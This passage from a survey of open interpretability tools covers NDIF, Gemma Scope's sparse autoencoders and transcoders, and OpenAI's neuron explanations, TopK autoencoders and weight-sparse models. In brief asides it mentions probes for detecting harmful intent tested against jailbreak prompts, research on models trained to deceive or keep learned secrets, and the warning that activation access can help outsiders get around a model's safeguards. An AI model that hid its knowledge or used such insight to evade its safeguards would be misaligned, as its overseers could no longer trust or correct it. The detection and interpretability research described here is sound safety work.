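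NDIF's computers are at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) at the University of Illinois. The original plan relied on DeltaAI, a cluster of Nvidia GH200 chips. According to NCSA's *NSF Awards Additional $9.8 Million for Delta, DeltaAI*, the cluster would let academics work routinely with models of hundreds of billions of parameters. DeltaAI has its own public funding, so the $9 million understates what taxpayers spend on the service.

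### The models on offer

By June 2026, NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box* described a modest set of seven machines on Delta, DeltaAI's older companion system. One had eight H200 processors and the other six had four A40s each, for a total of 32 processors. The service offered four models. Llama 3.1 8B and 70B were "hot", which presumably means loaded and ready, while Llama 3.1 405B and the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1 were "warm". The eight H200s have about 1,130 gigabytes of memory in total, which is enough for either of the two large models, if DeepSeek R1 runs in its published 8-bit form, but not for both at once.

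All four models were old by the field's standards. The newest, DeepSeek R1, came out in January 2025. Users can also request other models. NDIF recruited testers in autumn 2025 for a system that swaps models in on request, and by April 2026 it offered on-demand deployment, according to its *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*. Users could also deploy checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different stages of its training. The examples included gpt-oss-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and FLUX.1-Schnell, which generates images. NDIF has also opened Workbench, a website where people can explore a 405-billion-parameter model without writing code.

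NDIF counts more than 110 published papers that used the service or the library. The total doesn't separate researchers who needed the remote machines from those who ran nnsight on a small model of their own. The second group could have used TransformerLens or pyvene, so only the first group's papers provide much evidence of whether NDIF has narrowed the gap that its developers measured.

NSF pays for NDIF to run models but not to train them, so NDIF depends on companies publishing their models' parameters. It can offer Llama 3.1 405B because Meta has done this, but it can't offer Claude or GPT-4 because Anthropic and OpenAI have not. *NNsight and NDIF* suggests that a company could run the same system on its own servers and let outsiders experiment on its models without releasing the parameters. This is technically feasible and would cost very little compared with training a frontier model.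 But the company would have to accept the risk that outsiders learn from the activations how its model works or how to get around its safeguards. NDIF's developers warn that this kind of access can help people exploit a model's weaknesses.

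## Gemma Scope: sparse autoencoders from Google DeepMind

Gemma Scope is a free collection of sparse autoencoders that Google DeepMind trained on its open-weight Gemma models. TransformerLens and nnsight give researchers access to a model's activations, and Gemma Scope lets them break those activations into latents without training their own autoencoders. Google DeepMind announced a suite for Gemma 2 on 31 July 2024 (*Gemma Scope*, 2024) and followed it with a much larger one for Gemma 3 on 19 December 2025.

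Both suites come from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, whose members include Neel Nanda, the creator of TransformerLens. Between the two releases, the team tried sparse autoencoders on a practical safety task, found that a much simpler method did better, and made further research on them a lower priority.

### Encoder, decoder and threshold

Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, describe a sparse autoencoder as a pair of functions. The encoder takes an activation x, a list of n numbers, and computes a much longer list f(x), which has one strength for each of M latents:

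f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

The decoder uses those strengths to build an approximation of the activation, written x̂:

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

W_enc and W_dec are matrices (tables of learned numbers), and b_enc and b_dec are lists of learned constants. Each column of W_dec holds the direction of one latent. In the Lisbon example, the decoder would add 6 times the "city" column, 4 times the "Portugal" column and 2 times the "destination of a journey" column, then add b_dec.

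The function σ decides which latents are active. Gemma Scope uses one called JumpReLU, which has a separate learned threshold θ for each latent:

JumpReLU(z) = z if z is above θ, and 0 otherwise

Suppose the "city" and "airport" latents both have a threshold of 1, and the encoder computes 6 for "city" and 0.4 for "airport". JumpReLU leaves "city" at 6 and sets "airport" to 0. Earlier autoencoders zeroed only the negative values and penalized the total size of the rest, so a single mechanism determined both which latents were active and how strong they were. TopK, another design, keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents. JumpReLU lets the number vary, so a simple word can use fewer latents than a complicated one.

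Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss as small as possible:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₀

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. In the second, ‖f(x)‖₀ is the number of active latents and λ is the penalty for each one. If λ is 1 and three latents leave an error of 5, the loss is 8. A fourth latent that reduced the error to 4.5 would raise the loss to 8.5, but one that reduced the error to 3 would lower the loss to 7. A higher λ therefore produces fewer active latents and a less accurate reconstruction.

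The number of active latents changes in whole steps, so a tiny change in a threshold usually doesn't affect it, and ordinary training gets no signal about which way to move the threshold. Lieberum and colleagues replaced the missing signal with an approximation called a straight-through estimator.

### Sparsity and added loss

Researchers usually judge a sparse autoencoder by two numbers. Sparsity, or L0, is the average number of active latents per token, and a lower value leaves fewer latents for a person to interpret. Added language-model loss, or delta loss, is how much worse the model predicts the next token when researchers replace its activation at one place with the autoencoder's reconstruction. A perfect reconstruction would add no loss. Lowering one number tends to raise the other, so a comparison between two autoencoders is fair only if they have a similar L0.

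Another measure, the fraction of variance unexplained, compares only the activation with its reconstruction. It divides the squared error by the error from always guessing the average activation. An autoencoder can do well on this measure and still lose a small detail that the model needs, which would show up in the added loss.

Neither kind of measure shows whether the latents correspond to anything real in the model, and Lieberum and colleagues acknowledged that the field had not agreed on a reliable test of quality. In an earlier study by the team, human raters found the latents of JumpReLU, TopK and a third design about equally easy to interpret, though JumpReLU had a slightly better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction.

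The 2024 autoencoders worked better on some parts of the model and some kinds of text than on others. Reconstructing the residual stream added more loss than reconstructing the output of a single component, probably because an error in the residual stream affects every later layer. Of the kinds of text tested, the autoencoders did best on mathematics problems and worst on Europarl, a multilingual dataset. Lieberum and colleagues suspected that the Europarl result was due to training the autoencoders mostly on English text. Someone studying how Gemma handles Finnish should therefore trust the latents less.

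### Transcoders and autoencoders that span layers

A sparse autoencoder describes what an activation contains, but a researcher may want to know what the model does with it. A transcoder imitates one layer's multi-layer perceptron. It reads the input x of that component and predicts its output y:

ŷ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

Training minimises ‖y − ŷ‖² while keeping few latents active. If the model's attention patterns are held fixed, one transcoder latent's direct effect on another can be calculated by multiplication and addition, which makes transcoders useful for tracing how a model reaches an answer. A skip transcoder adds a term, W_skip x, for the part of the output that is a linear function of the input, so the latents only have to account for the rest.

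Some concepts are spread over several layers, and a separate autoencoder for each layer would capture only part of such a concept. A crosscoder uses one set of latents for the activations of several layers. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained a version in which each latent reads from a single layer and helps to reconstruct that layer and any later ones, so it can't use a later layer to explain an earlier one.

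A cross-layer transcoder, a design from Anthropic, does for transcoders what a crosscoder does for autoencoders. Its prediction for the third layer's perceptron, for example, combines latents that read from the first three layers:

ŷ₃ = W₁₃f₁ + W₂₃f₂ + W₃₃f₃ + b₃

Here f₁ holds the strengths of the latents that read from layer 1, and W₁₃ holds their contributions to layer 3. Each pair of layers has its own matrix. A model with 26 layers has 351 such pairs, and one with 52 layers has 1,378, so doubling the depth roughly quadruples the number of parameters.

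### The 2024 suite and its 20 pebibytes of activations

The original Gemma Scope covers every layer of the Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and three layers of the 27-billion-parameter model. In each layer of the two smaller models, Lieberum and colleagues trained autoencoders of two sizes on the attention output, the multilayer perceptron's output and the residual stream. These models have 26 and 42 layers, which makes 408 autoencoders, consistent with the team's count of more than 400 in the main release. Including the versions with different levels of sparsity, the total is more than 2,000.

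The main release has more than 30 million latents, though many probably overlap. The smallest autoencoders have about 16,000 latents each and the largest about a million. A wider autoencoder reconstructs activations better at the same sparsity, but it may use its extra latents to split a concept that a narrower one already captures, such as "city", into "port" and "capital". The team released autoencoders of several widths for the same place in the model so that others could study this splitting.

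Training the suite took more than 20 per cent of the computing power that went into GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, and the team saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk (a pebibyte is a little over a million gigabytes). The storage for one place in one model is easy to check. *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness*, a 2026 paper that used Gemma 2, gives the width of the 9-billion-parameter model as 3,584. The team stored each number in four bytes and trained most autoencoders on 8 billion tokens:

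8,000,000,000 × 3,584 × 4 bytes ≈ 115 trillion bytes ≈ 104 tebibytes

Lieberum and colleagues rounded this to 100 tebibytes. All the places in the two smaller models came to about 17 pebibytes, and the rest was used for longer training runs, the 27-billion-parameter model and some spare data.

The team stored Gemma's activations on disk instead of running the model again each time it trained an autoencoder. It estimated that storing them for 10 to 100 days typically cost at most a tenth as much as generating them again. Storing them also let the researchers retrain an autoencoder with a different λ whenever they wanted.

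A single training run needed fairly little compute. An autoencoder with 131,000 latents took 45 milliseconds to process 4,096 activations on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips. At that rate, 8 billion activations take about 24 hours. A university laboratory could manage one such run if it could also store or generate the activations and feed them to the chips fast enough, which meant reading more than a gibibyte per second from disk. Repeating this for every layer of two models, at several levels of sparsity, is much harder without a company's data centre, and a large company did supply the suite, as both economic accounts predict.

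The suite came with a tutorial. The team also published Mishax, a small library that János Kramár wrote to help adapt their interpretability code to new Gemma models. Staff of the hosting platform Neuronpedia helped build a demo.

### Two licences for one experiment

Google DeepMind released both suites under CC-BY-4.0, a Creative Commons licence that allows any use, including commercial use, as long as the source is credited. The Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 models themselves have a stricter licence. According to The Decoder's *Google's new open TranslateGemma models bring translation for 55 languages*, Google's terms for Gemma allow commercial use, modification and redistribution, but prohibit certain applications and require anyone who redistributes the model to include the same terms. Google therefore calls the models "open weights" rather than "open source".

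Gemma Scope's autoencoders are of little use without activations from Gemma, so in practice researchers who use them also have to accept Gemma's terms. The autoencoders' own permissive licence is still useful to people who want to copy, alter or host them, as Neuronpedia does.

Neither suite covers Gemini, Google's closed commercial models. Outsiders could do little with autoencoders for Gemini without access to its activations. Lieberum and colleagues similarly noted that much earlier work from other laboratories used proprietary models that the wider community could not build on.

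### A simpler method does better at detecting harmful intent

In 2024, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind said its two main goals were to scale sparse autoencoders to larger models and do more basic research on them. But the team had no direct way to check whether the latents were the model's real concepts, because nobody has a list of those concepts. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore looked for a task that matters outside interpretability, where they could compare the autoencoders with an existing method. They published their results in March 2025.

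The task was to detect harmful intent in prompts to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The existing method was a linear probe, which needs labelled examples but no autoencoder. It multiplies each number in an activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

A high score means the prompt is probably harmful. The alternative was a sparse probe, which makes the same kind of calculation from the strengths of 1 to 50 latents.

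Smith and colleagues thought the sparse probe might outperform a linear probe on unfamiliar prompts, though they did not expect it to do so on prompts like those in its training set. A linear probe can exploit any accidental pattern in its training examples, such as a difference in punctuation. This should be harder for a probe limited to a few recognisable concepts.

They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts from different sources. Some of the harmful requests came with jailbreaks (text designed to get past a model's refusals) that were not in the training data. Other prompts looked dangerous but weren't, such as a request to repeat a harmful instruction in capital letters.

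The linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training prompts and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing would get 0.5. A probe using one latent couldn't fit even the training prompts. With about 20 latents, the sparse probe did well on familiar kinds of prompt but distinctly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar ones, where the team had hoped it would do better. Training the autoencoders further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

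The reconstruction had lost some of the relevant information. When the team trained a linear probe on the reconstruction x̂ instead of the original activation x, its performance fell by 0.0018 on familiar prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. Average reconstruction error is a poor way to detect this kind of loss, because the missing part may be tiny compared with the rest of the activation.

Smith and colleagues could not say why the sparse probes did worse. The model may not represent harmful intent as a single concept, or even as a simple combination of a few. Or the autoencoders may have missed the directions that matter, or learned latents for misleading patterns as readily as for useful ones. Better training might recover the missing directions, but it would not help if the model has no compact representation of harmful intent.

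The autoencoders did help the researchers find a flaw in their data. While preparing the test, they noticed that a latent for question marks separated the harmless prompts from the harmful ones very well, because the harmful prompts were all instructions and only the harmless dataset contained questions. They removed this and other accidental differences, which made the comparison somewhat unfair to the autoencoders because the linear probe also benefited from the cleaning. This advantage may be small, since *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods without autoencoders were about as good at identifying such patterns and poor-quality data.

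Kantamneni and colleagues set out to find conditions in which probes based on autoencoders would have an advantage. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the project, they wrote that promising early results repeatedly disappeared when they tried hard to find a strong alternative. Two of the five authors, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, also belonged to the Google DeepMind team, so the work isn't fully independent confirmation.

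### Less priority for research on the tool

Smith and colleagues announced that the team would give less priority to fundamental research on sparse autoencoders, at least in the short term. It would instead study topics such as what changes inside a model between versions, models that researchers have trained to deceive, and models that reason at length before answering. They also speculated that the field had invested too much in sparse autoencoders.

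They based this decision mainly on accumulated negative results from other groups, who had tried to use autoencoders to steer models or make them forget dangerous knowledge. Their own experiment would not have been enough, because it tested only one concept in one model, and they cautioned that a single failure might only show that the task was a poor fit. They reasoned that if the method were a large step forward, it should not be so hard to find a realistic task where it beats a simple alternative.

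This is a good reason not to expect a breakthrough from autoencoders, but a weaker reason not to explore with them. A linear probe can look only for what a researcher has already thought of and labelled. The latent for question marks was useful because nobody had thought to look for it. Smith and colleagues accepted this and wanted to keep autoencoders available for investigating mysterious failures.

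### Gemma Scope 2

The second suite covers both the base and chat versions of all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), producing it involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion parameters in total. The original suite used about a fifth as much storage, and its autoencoders had hundreds of billions of parameters. The second suite was, to the company's knowledge, the largest open release of interpretability tools by any AI laboratory.

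Every layer of every model has autoencoders for the same three places as before, and transcoders with and without the skip term. Four layers of each model have a wider choice of widths and sparsity levels, and a crosscoder that spans all four. McDougall and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders only for the 270-million and 1-billion-parameter models, because the computation needed rises steeply with depth. To save time, they initialized these from single-layer transcoders they had already trained, skipping latents that represented much the same concept as one from an earlier layer.

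Several changes addressed weaknesses in the 2024 suite. One was Matryoshka training, which arranges the latents in nested groups and trains each group to reconstruct the activation on its own. The smallest group has too few latents to include one that covers only Portugal, so it tends to learn broader concepts such as "city". This should reduce feature absorption, in which a broad latent such as "city" stays at zero even though the text mentions Lisbon.

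The team also changed the penalty in the loss. For a target of L* active latents, the new version is:

penalty = λ(2/L*)(‖f(x)‖₀ − L*)²

With a target of 50, the penalty is 4λ for a token that activates 60 latents and zero for one that activates 50. This makes it easier to reach a chosen sparsity than trying one λ after another. Latents that are active on a large share of tokens are often hard to interpret, so a separate penalty discourages them. Smith and colleagues had tested a version of this penalty in the same set of results as the failed probes.

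The team also drew on those experiments to improve its chat autoencoders. In 2024, it had trained its few chat autoencoders on ordinary text formatted as conversation. For the new suite, it further trained each base model's autoencoders on the chat model's replies to prompts from two public datasets. Smith and colleagues had recommended this method after finding that autoencoders with some training on real replies were better at detecting harmful intent.

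### Evaluation of the second suite

McDougall and colleagues tested the new suite on much the same measures as the old one. Replacing the residual stream with a reconstruction again added more loss than replacing a component's output. The new penalty removed all latents active on more than 10 per cent of tokens. Wider autoencoders and those with more active latents gave better reconstructions, with no significant effect on the latents' interpretability. Adding the skip term improved transcoders at a given sparsity, so Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends the skip versions.

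To measure interpretability, the team used only a language model, whereas the 2024 report had also drawn on human raters. The model read passages that activated a latent and passages that didn't, and wrote an explanation of the difference. It then received the explanation with a shuffled list of passages and had to pick out those that activated the latent. Latents that were active less often tended to score higher. The method is practical for a suite with millions of latents, but a good score shows only that the explanation predicts where a latent is active, not that the model being studied makes much use of the latent.

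The team also compared attribution graphs built with different transcoders and found that cross-layer transcoders needed fewer latents than single-layer ones to account for the same share of the influence on the output. Anthropic had found the same with its own models. The published comparison uses only one prompt to the 1-billion-parameter chat model, so it doesn't show how large the advantage usually is.

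None of these tests repeats the March comparison, in which the autoencoders did worse than a linear probe. McDougall and colleagues list as an open problem whether anyone can find practical tasks for comparing autoencoders with simple alternatives. The new training methods may well have narrowed the gap, but the evaluation gives no evidence either way.

### Why the team released it anyway

Google DeepMind mentioned the lower priority in the announcement and hoped that the suite would still be useful to the community. McDougall and colleagues added that the quality of outside research with the first suite had encouraged them. They had become less interested in designing new autoencoders, but remained interested in using existing ones to trace long computations and debug strange behaviour. The company's main examples of research that the first suite had made possible were studies of hallucination,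 secrets that a model has learned but doesn't reveal, and ways to train safer models.

The second suite also took the team less work than the first. Callum McDougall and colleagues largely kept the 2024 training method and adapted the existing code and tutorial. Their paper has six authors, compared with ten for the original, and credits McDougall with most of the project. The second suite needed much more computing and storage, but a company that already runs data centres can supply those more easily than it can spare several researchers for a year.

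Olson's argument does not fit this release well. If a large member supplies only what it needs for itself, the team should have built less once its own interest had declined. Lerner and Tirole's account fits slightly better, since good tools encourage outside researchers to study Google's models instead of a competitor's, and some of what they learn about jailbreaks will help Google. However, the team did not give this as a reason, and a wish to help safety research would produce the same release. The decision rested with a company whose researchers had publicly lowered their expectations of the technique, so users have little assurance of a third suite.

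### What outside researchers have done with the suites

Having every layer and every size available makes some studies much easier. *CodeCircuit* (2026), which studied whether a model's internal computation reveals that the code it wrote is wrong, built its attribution graphs from the Gemma 2 transcoders on a single graphics processor. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) examined automatic labels for latents across languages and rewordings, mainly in Gemma 3 27B. It repeated the core analysis on the 1- and 12-billion-parameter models and found the same pattern. Without the suite, the researchers would have had to train autoencoders for all three models.

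In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, independent researcher Chopra (2026) used Gemma Scope 2 to study what further training changes inside a model. Chopra trained separate copies of the Gemma 3 1B chat model on logical inference, arithmetic, refusing harmful requests and calling software tools, then measured the change using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

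The raw activations hardly changed, with a similarity of at least 0.960 in every layer tested, but the latents changed much more. In the model trained on logical inference, the latents' similarity to the original was 0.874 in layer 7 and 0.557 in layer 22. In the model trained to refuse harmful requests, it was 0.898 in layer 7 and 0.707 in layer 22. Chopra concluded that training had changed particular concepts while leaving the overall activations almost intact.

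The autoencoder may exaggerate the effect. With a threshold of 1, a latent whose value rises from 0.99 to 1.01 jumps from 0 to 1.01 in the output, although almost nothing has changed in the model. Many such jumps could lower the similarity considerably. Chopra correctly argued that the changes must come from the model because the autoencoders stayed fixed, but the size of the changes remains uncertain. Random changes to the activations, matched in size to the real ones, would show how much of the fall to expect from the thresholds alone.

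*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) tested six common benchmarks on a Gemma Scope autoencoder from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. For comparison, the researchers built an autoencoder with random directions instead of learned ones and set its threshold so that about 125 latents were active per token, as in the real one. The random autoencoder scored well below the real one on all six benchmarks, so the Gemma Scope latents do contain information that random directions lack. But it still scored 0.744 and 0.745 on the two benchmarks that use latents as probes, and someone who saw only those scores might mistake it for a weak but working autoencoder.

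All these studies used Gemma 2 or Gemma 3. Google's *Gemma Scope* documentation page offers suites for only those two generations. A hackathon team wanted to examine how deeply Gemma 4 refuses dangerous biology questions, but Google had released no autoencoders for it, so the team trained its own from scratch (*BioRefusalAudit*, 2026). In May, Decode Research, the outside group that worked on Anthropic's circuit-tracing library, released autoencoders for two of the smaller Gemma 4 models (Neuronpedia, 2026).

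## OpenAI's sparse autoencoders and sparse models

OpenAI's main interpretability releases are neuron explanations (2023), the Transformer Debugger (2024), a collection of sparse autoencoders (2024), and a family of small language models with very few connections (2025). OpenAI trained its largest autoencoder on GPT-4, whose parameters are secret, and did not release that autoencoder. Google DeepMind, by contrast, trained its Gemma Scope autoencoders on models that anyone can download.

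### Explanations for 307,200 neurons

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, May 2023) used GPT-4 to write and score an explanation for every neuron in GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2. For each neuron, GPT-4 receives passages with the neuron's activation listed for every token, and writes a short explanation such as "words about ships". Then, given only the explanation and some text, it predicts the activation at each token. The score measures how closely the predictions match the real activations. If the real activations on four tokens are 0, 8, 0 and 6, predictions of 0, 7, 0 and 7 score well.

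Most of the explanations scored poorly. In its announcement of the same title, OpenAI reported that just over 1,000 neurons, or about one in 300, had explanations that scored at least 0.8, and said most of those neurons weren't very interesting. GPT-4 also wrote worse explanations than people did. One likely reason for the low scores is that many neurons have mixed meanings, which no short phrase can cover.

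Even a high score can be misleading. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) gives the example of a neuron that responds at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An explanation that covers every use of "stop" still scores well, because the score depends mainly on whether the explanation covers the text where the neuron is active and gives too little weight to text where it is silent.

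OpenAI released all the explanations and scores, sample passages with activations, lists of each neuron's strongest connections, and a website for browsing them. It also released code that uses its paid API to explain and score other neurons. In July 2023 it added explanations for GPT-2 Small.

The data were probably worth more to a small laboratory than the code. EleutherAI estimated that explaining 1.5 million features with earlier methods would cost about $200,000, or 13 cents each. At that rate, 307,200 explanations would cost about $41,000. EleutherAI's newer method cut the $200,000 to $1,300 with an open-weight model, so reusing OpenAI's data now saves much less.

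The data also contain a known error. OpenAI ran GPT-2 with a faster version of one of its functions, according to the repository's README file (reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, a public index of open-source projects). This changed the neurons' activations slightly, so activations recomputed with standard code may not match exactly. In GPT-2 Small, the median difference was 0.0090, and one value in a thousand was off by more than 0.1736.

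In March 2024, OpenAI released the Transformer Debugger, a browser application for investigating small models' behavior, such as why a model chose one token over another. Researchers could use it to intervene on neurons, attention heads and autoencoder latents in GPT-2 without writing code.

### The TopK rule

OpenAI published a set of autoencoders for GPT-2 Small in December 2023, according to Neuronpedia. The June 2024 release came with a new training method.

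Earlier sparse autoencoders, with their penalty on the latents' total strength, usually had this loss:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is again the reconstruction error, and ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the latents' strengths. This penalty has two drawbacks. Researchers can't know in advance which λ will give, say, 32 active latents per token, so they have to train with several values and compare. The penalty also makes every active latent too weak. If one latent alone should have strength 6 and λ is 2, training minimises (6 − z)² + 2z, which is lowest at z = 5.

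The autoencoders in the 2024 release use a rule called TopK, which Makhzani and Frey introduced in 2013. The encoder computes a value for every latent, keeps the K largest and sets the rest to zero:

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_pre))

If K is 3 and the values are 6, 4, 2, 0.4 and 0.3, the decoder receives 6, 4, 2, 0 and 0. Since K fixes the number of active latents, the loss needs only the reconstruction error, ‖x − x̂‖². Researchers choose the sparsity directly instead of tuning λ, and no penalty pushes the surviving values toward zero. They can also compare two autoencoders at exactly the same sparsity. In tests on GPT-2 Small and GPT-4, TopK gave better reconstructions than the older design with the same number of active latents.

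This simpler approach requires every token to use exactly K latents. Gao and colleagues said this was probably not ideal and would have preferred to fix only the average number per token. Gemma Scope's JumpReLU avoids this restriction but brings back a penalty that researchers have to tune.

Another problem with large autoencoders is that many latents stop activating during training and never recover, which wastes computation. Without countermeasures, up to 90 per cent of the latents in OpenAI's tests died. The team reduced this by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and by adding a second loss term that trains dead latents to predict what the live ones missed. Only 7 per cent of the latents in its largest autoencoder were dead. In an earlier Anthropic autoencoder, only 12 million of 34 million latents were alive.

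### Sixteen million latents on GPT-4

The largest autoencoder had 16 million latents and was trained on GPT-4's activations for 40 billion tokens. When its reconstructions replaced the activations at one layer, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10 per cent of GPT-4's computing power, so the reconstructions had lost a lot of the information GPT-4 uses.

By a more common measure, which compares the damage from the reconstruction with the damage from setting the whole activation to zero, the same autoencoder recovered 98.2 per cent of the model's performance. Zeroing the residual stream damages a model so badly that even a poor reconstruction scores well, so the team preferred the comparison in computing power.

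They also fitted a formula for how the reconstruction error, L, depends on the number of latents, n, and the number of active latents, k. Always guessing the average activation would give an error of 1.

L(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 log k − 0.017 log n − 0.042 log k log n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 log k)

With 32 active latents, the formula gives an error of 0.43 for 100,000 latents and 0.30 for 16 million. Its second term doesn't depend on the total number of latents and is about 0.20 in both cases. If the formula holds beyond the sizes tested, adding latents would never bring the error below that. Gao and colleagues suggested that activations may contain unstructured noise, or structure that sparse autoencoders don't capture.

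They also cautioned that many latents, especially in GPT-4, were still active on text that didn't fit a single concept, and that the 64-token pieces of training text were probably too short to show GPT-4's more interesting behaviour.

### What OpenAI published of the GPT-4 autoencoder

OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) announced a paper, code and feature visualisations. The paper's abstract also lists autoencoders "for open-source models" among the releases, but the detailed list in the paper includes only one such model, GPT-2 Small, as does the README reproduced by Ecosyste.ms. For GPT-4, OpenAI released only the visualiser, a website with precomputed information about the latents, and not the autoencoder's parameters.

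Outsiders can therefore replicate the method but not the main result. Anyone can train a TopK autoencoder on an open-weight model, and other groups have reimplemented the recipe. Anyone can also download the GPT-2 autoencoders and recompute their scores. But nobody outside OpenAI can check the 10 per cent figure, the share of dead latents or the constants in the formula. Visitors to the website can judge whether a latent's example passages seem to share a concept, but they can't enter their own sentences or increase the latent's activation to see what GPT-4 does.

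Without GPT-4's activations, outsiders could have done little with the autoencoder's parameters except study how the latents' directions relate to one another. The decoder has one row for each number in GPT-4's activation, so its shape would also have revealed the model's width. OpenAI keeps GPT-4's architecture secret, so it had an obvious reason not to disclose the width.

OpenAI has since released two much newer open-weight models under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, described in the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (OpenAI, 2025). Researchers can compute the models' activations and train autoencoders on them, but their findings may not hold for GPT-4.

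### Training a model that is easier to read

A sparse autoencoder is meant to untangle a model after training. In November 2025, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues instead trained models to be less tangled from the start, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. The post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* explains how the approaches differ. With sparse activations, each feature is active only occasionally but may still interact with thousands of others. If most of the weights (the parameters that connect one part of a model to another) are zero, each part can interact directly with only a few others.

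OpenAI trained the models, which resemble GPT-2, on Python code. After every training step, the training program keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. A zeroed weight can return if a later update makes it large enough, so training also determines which connections remain. The share of nonzero weights falls gradually, to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models.

The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens, and looked for the smallest part of the model that could do each one. They attached a switch to every node, meaning a neuron, a channel inside an attention head, or a point where a component reads from or writes to the residual stream. Switching a node off freezes it at its average activation. They trained the switches to leave as few nodes on as possible while keeping the task loss at 0.15. If every prompt had that loss,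 the model would give the correct token a probability of about 86 per cent.

### How the model closes a string

In Python, a piece of text that opens with a single quotation mark must close with one, and the same goes for double marks. Given an unfinished string, the model has to choose the right mark. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 edges, where an edge is one nonzero weight. It works as follows:

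1. The token that opens the string writes to the residual stream, using different channels for single and double marks.
2. Two neurons in the first layer read those channels. One is positive for either kind of mark, so it detects a quotation mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so it records the type.
3. In layer 10, an attention head looks back from the last token. Attention heads take information from the tokens whose "keys" best match the current token's "query". The detector neuron supplies the key, so the head finds the opening mark and ignores the text in between.
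4. The head copies the type from that position to the last token. A positive value makes the model predict a double mark, and a negative value a single one.

The circuit is sufficient for the task, since the model still succeeds with everything else frozen. It is also necessary, since the model does badly when the researchers remove these few nodes. Its components have 41 connections to the rest of the model, of which the circuit uses 9. Some nodes have the same meaning throughout the training data, but others do not.

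A second circuit provided a harder test because the explanation predicted mistakes that nobody had yet seen. The model had to close a list with one bracket, or with two if the list was nested inside another. It detects opening brackets, averages the signal over all the tokens so far, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. If the threshold is 0.15, for example, two opening brackets in ten tokens average 0.2, so the model correctly predicts two closing brackets. In a list of 100 tokens, the same two opening brackets average only 0.02, so the model should wrongly predict one.

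The full, unpruned model did fail on long nested lists. The researchers could also cause the opposite error, making it treat a simple list as nested, by putting a comment with unmatched opening brackets before the list. Ordinary dense models of similar ability, in which nearly all weights are nonzero, also failed on long lists. These results are good evidence that the explanation is right, and some evidence that sparse and dense models solve the task in a similar way.

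The evidence covers only three circuits, though. The researchers chose them because they looked simple and spent about a day working through each by hand. They could only partly explain the third, which tracks whether a variable is a set or a string.

### Smaller circuits at a much higher cost

Across the tasks, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same pretraining loss. Matching the loss matters because a weaker model might do less and therefore have smaller circuits. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that circuit size is only a proxy for how well a person can understand the circuit.

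A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as an equally capable dense one, both to train and to run. The researchers expect better methods to reduce the gap, but they don't expect sparse models ever to be as efficient as dense ones, so they rule out building a frontier model this way. They also had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters. Even if that improved, the circuits for complicated behaviour might be too large for a person to follow.

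One way around this problem is to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. The researchers trained the two together, with "bridges" that translate activations between them at each layer. In one experiment, they changed the sparse model's channel for quote type from double to single and translated that change into the dense model, which became much more likely to predict a single quotation mark. A similar experiment on another task had a weaker effect. The researchers suggest training bridged models only on narrow topics that matter for safety, such as deception or refusal, but have not shown that this works.

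### What came with the sparse models

OpenAI's *Circuit Sparsity Visualizer and Models*, the guide to the release, lists all the models behind the paper's results. The string-closing model has 118 million parameters in total, and the model for the other two circuits has 475 million. OpenAI also published the models of different sizes and sparsities, two bridged models and three dense ones for comparison. The release also includes the pruned circuits, code for running the models and an interactive viewer. A separate page, OpenAI's *Sparse Model from Gao et al. 2025*, offers the 475-million-parameter model in ready-to-run form on Hugging Face.

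This release is much fuller than that of the GPT-4 autoencoder. Researchers can run the string-closing model on their own prompts, remove the 12 nodes and check the result. Repeating the training is harder. The guide, which OpenAI describes as AI-generated and lightly edited, has the placeholder "[todo]" where the exact training settings should be. According to the guide, the string-closing model also came from a somewhat older method than the one in the paper.

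Neuronpedia's *circuitgpt-python* page lists an OpenAI sparse model as a February 2026 release and lets users browse its neurons without installing anything. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, a 2026 ICML paper, uses a language model to test whether single weights in such models have one meaning across all the training data. This addresses a weakness of the original study, which identified circuits one task at a time.

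### Supporting code and maintained tools

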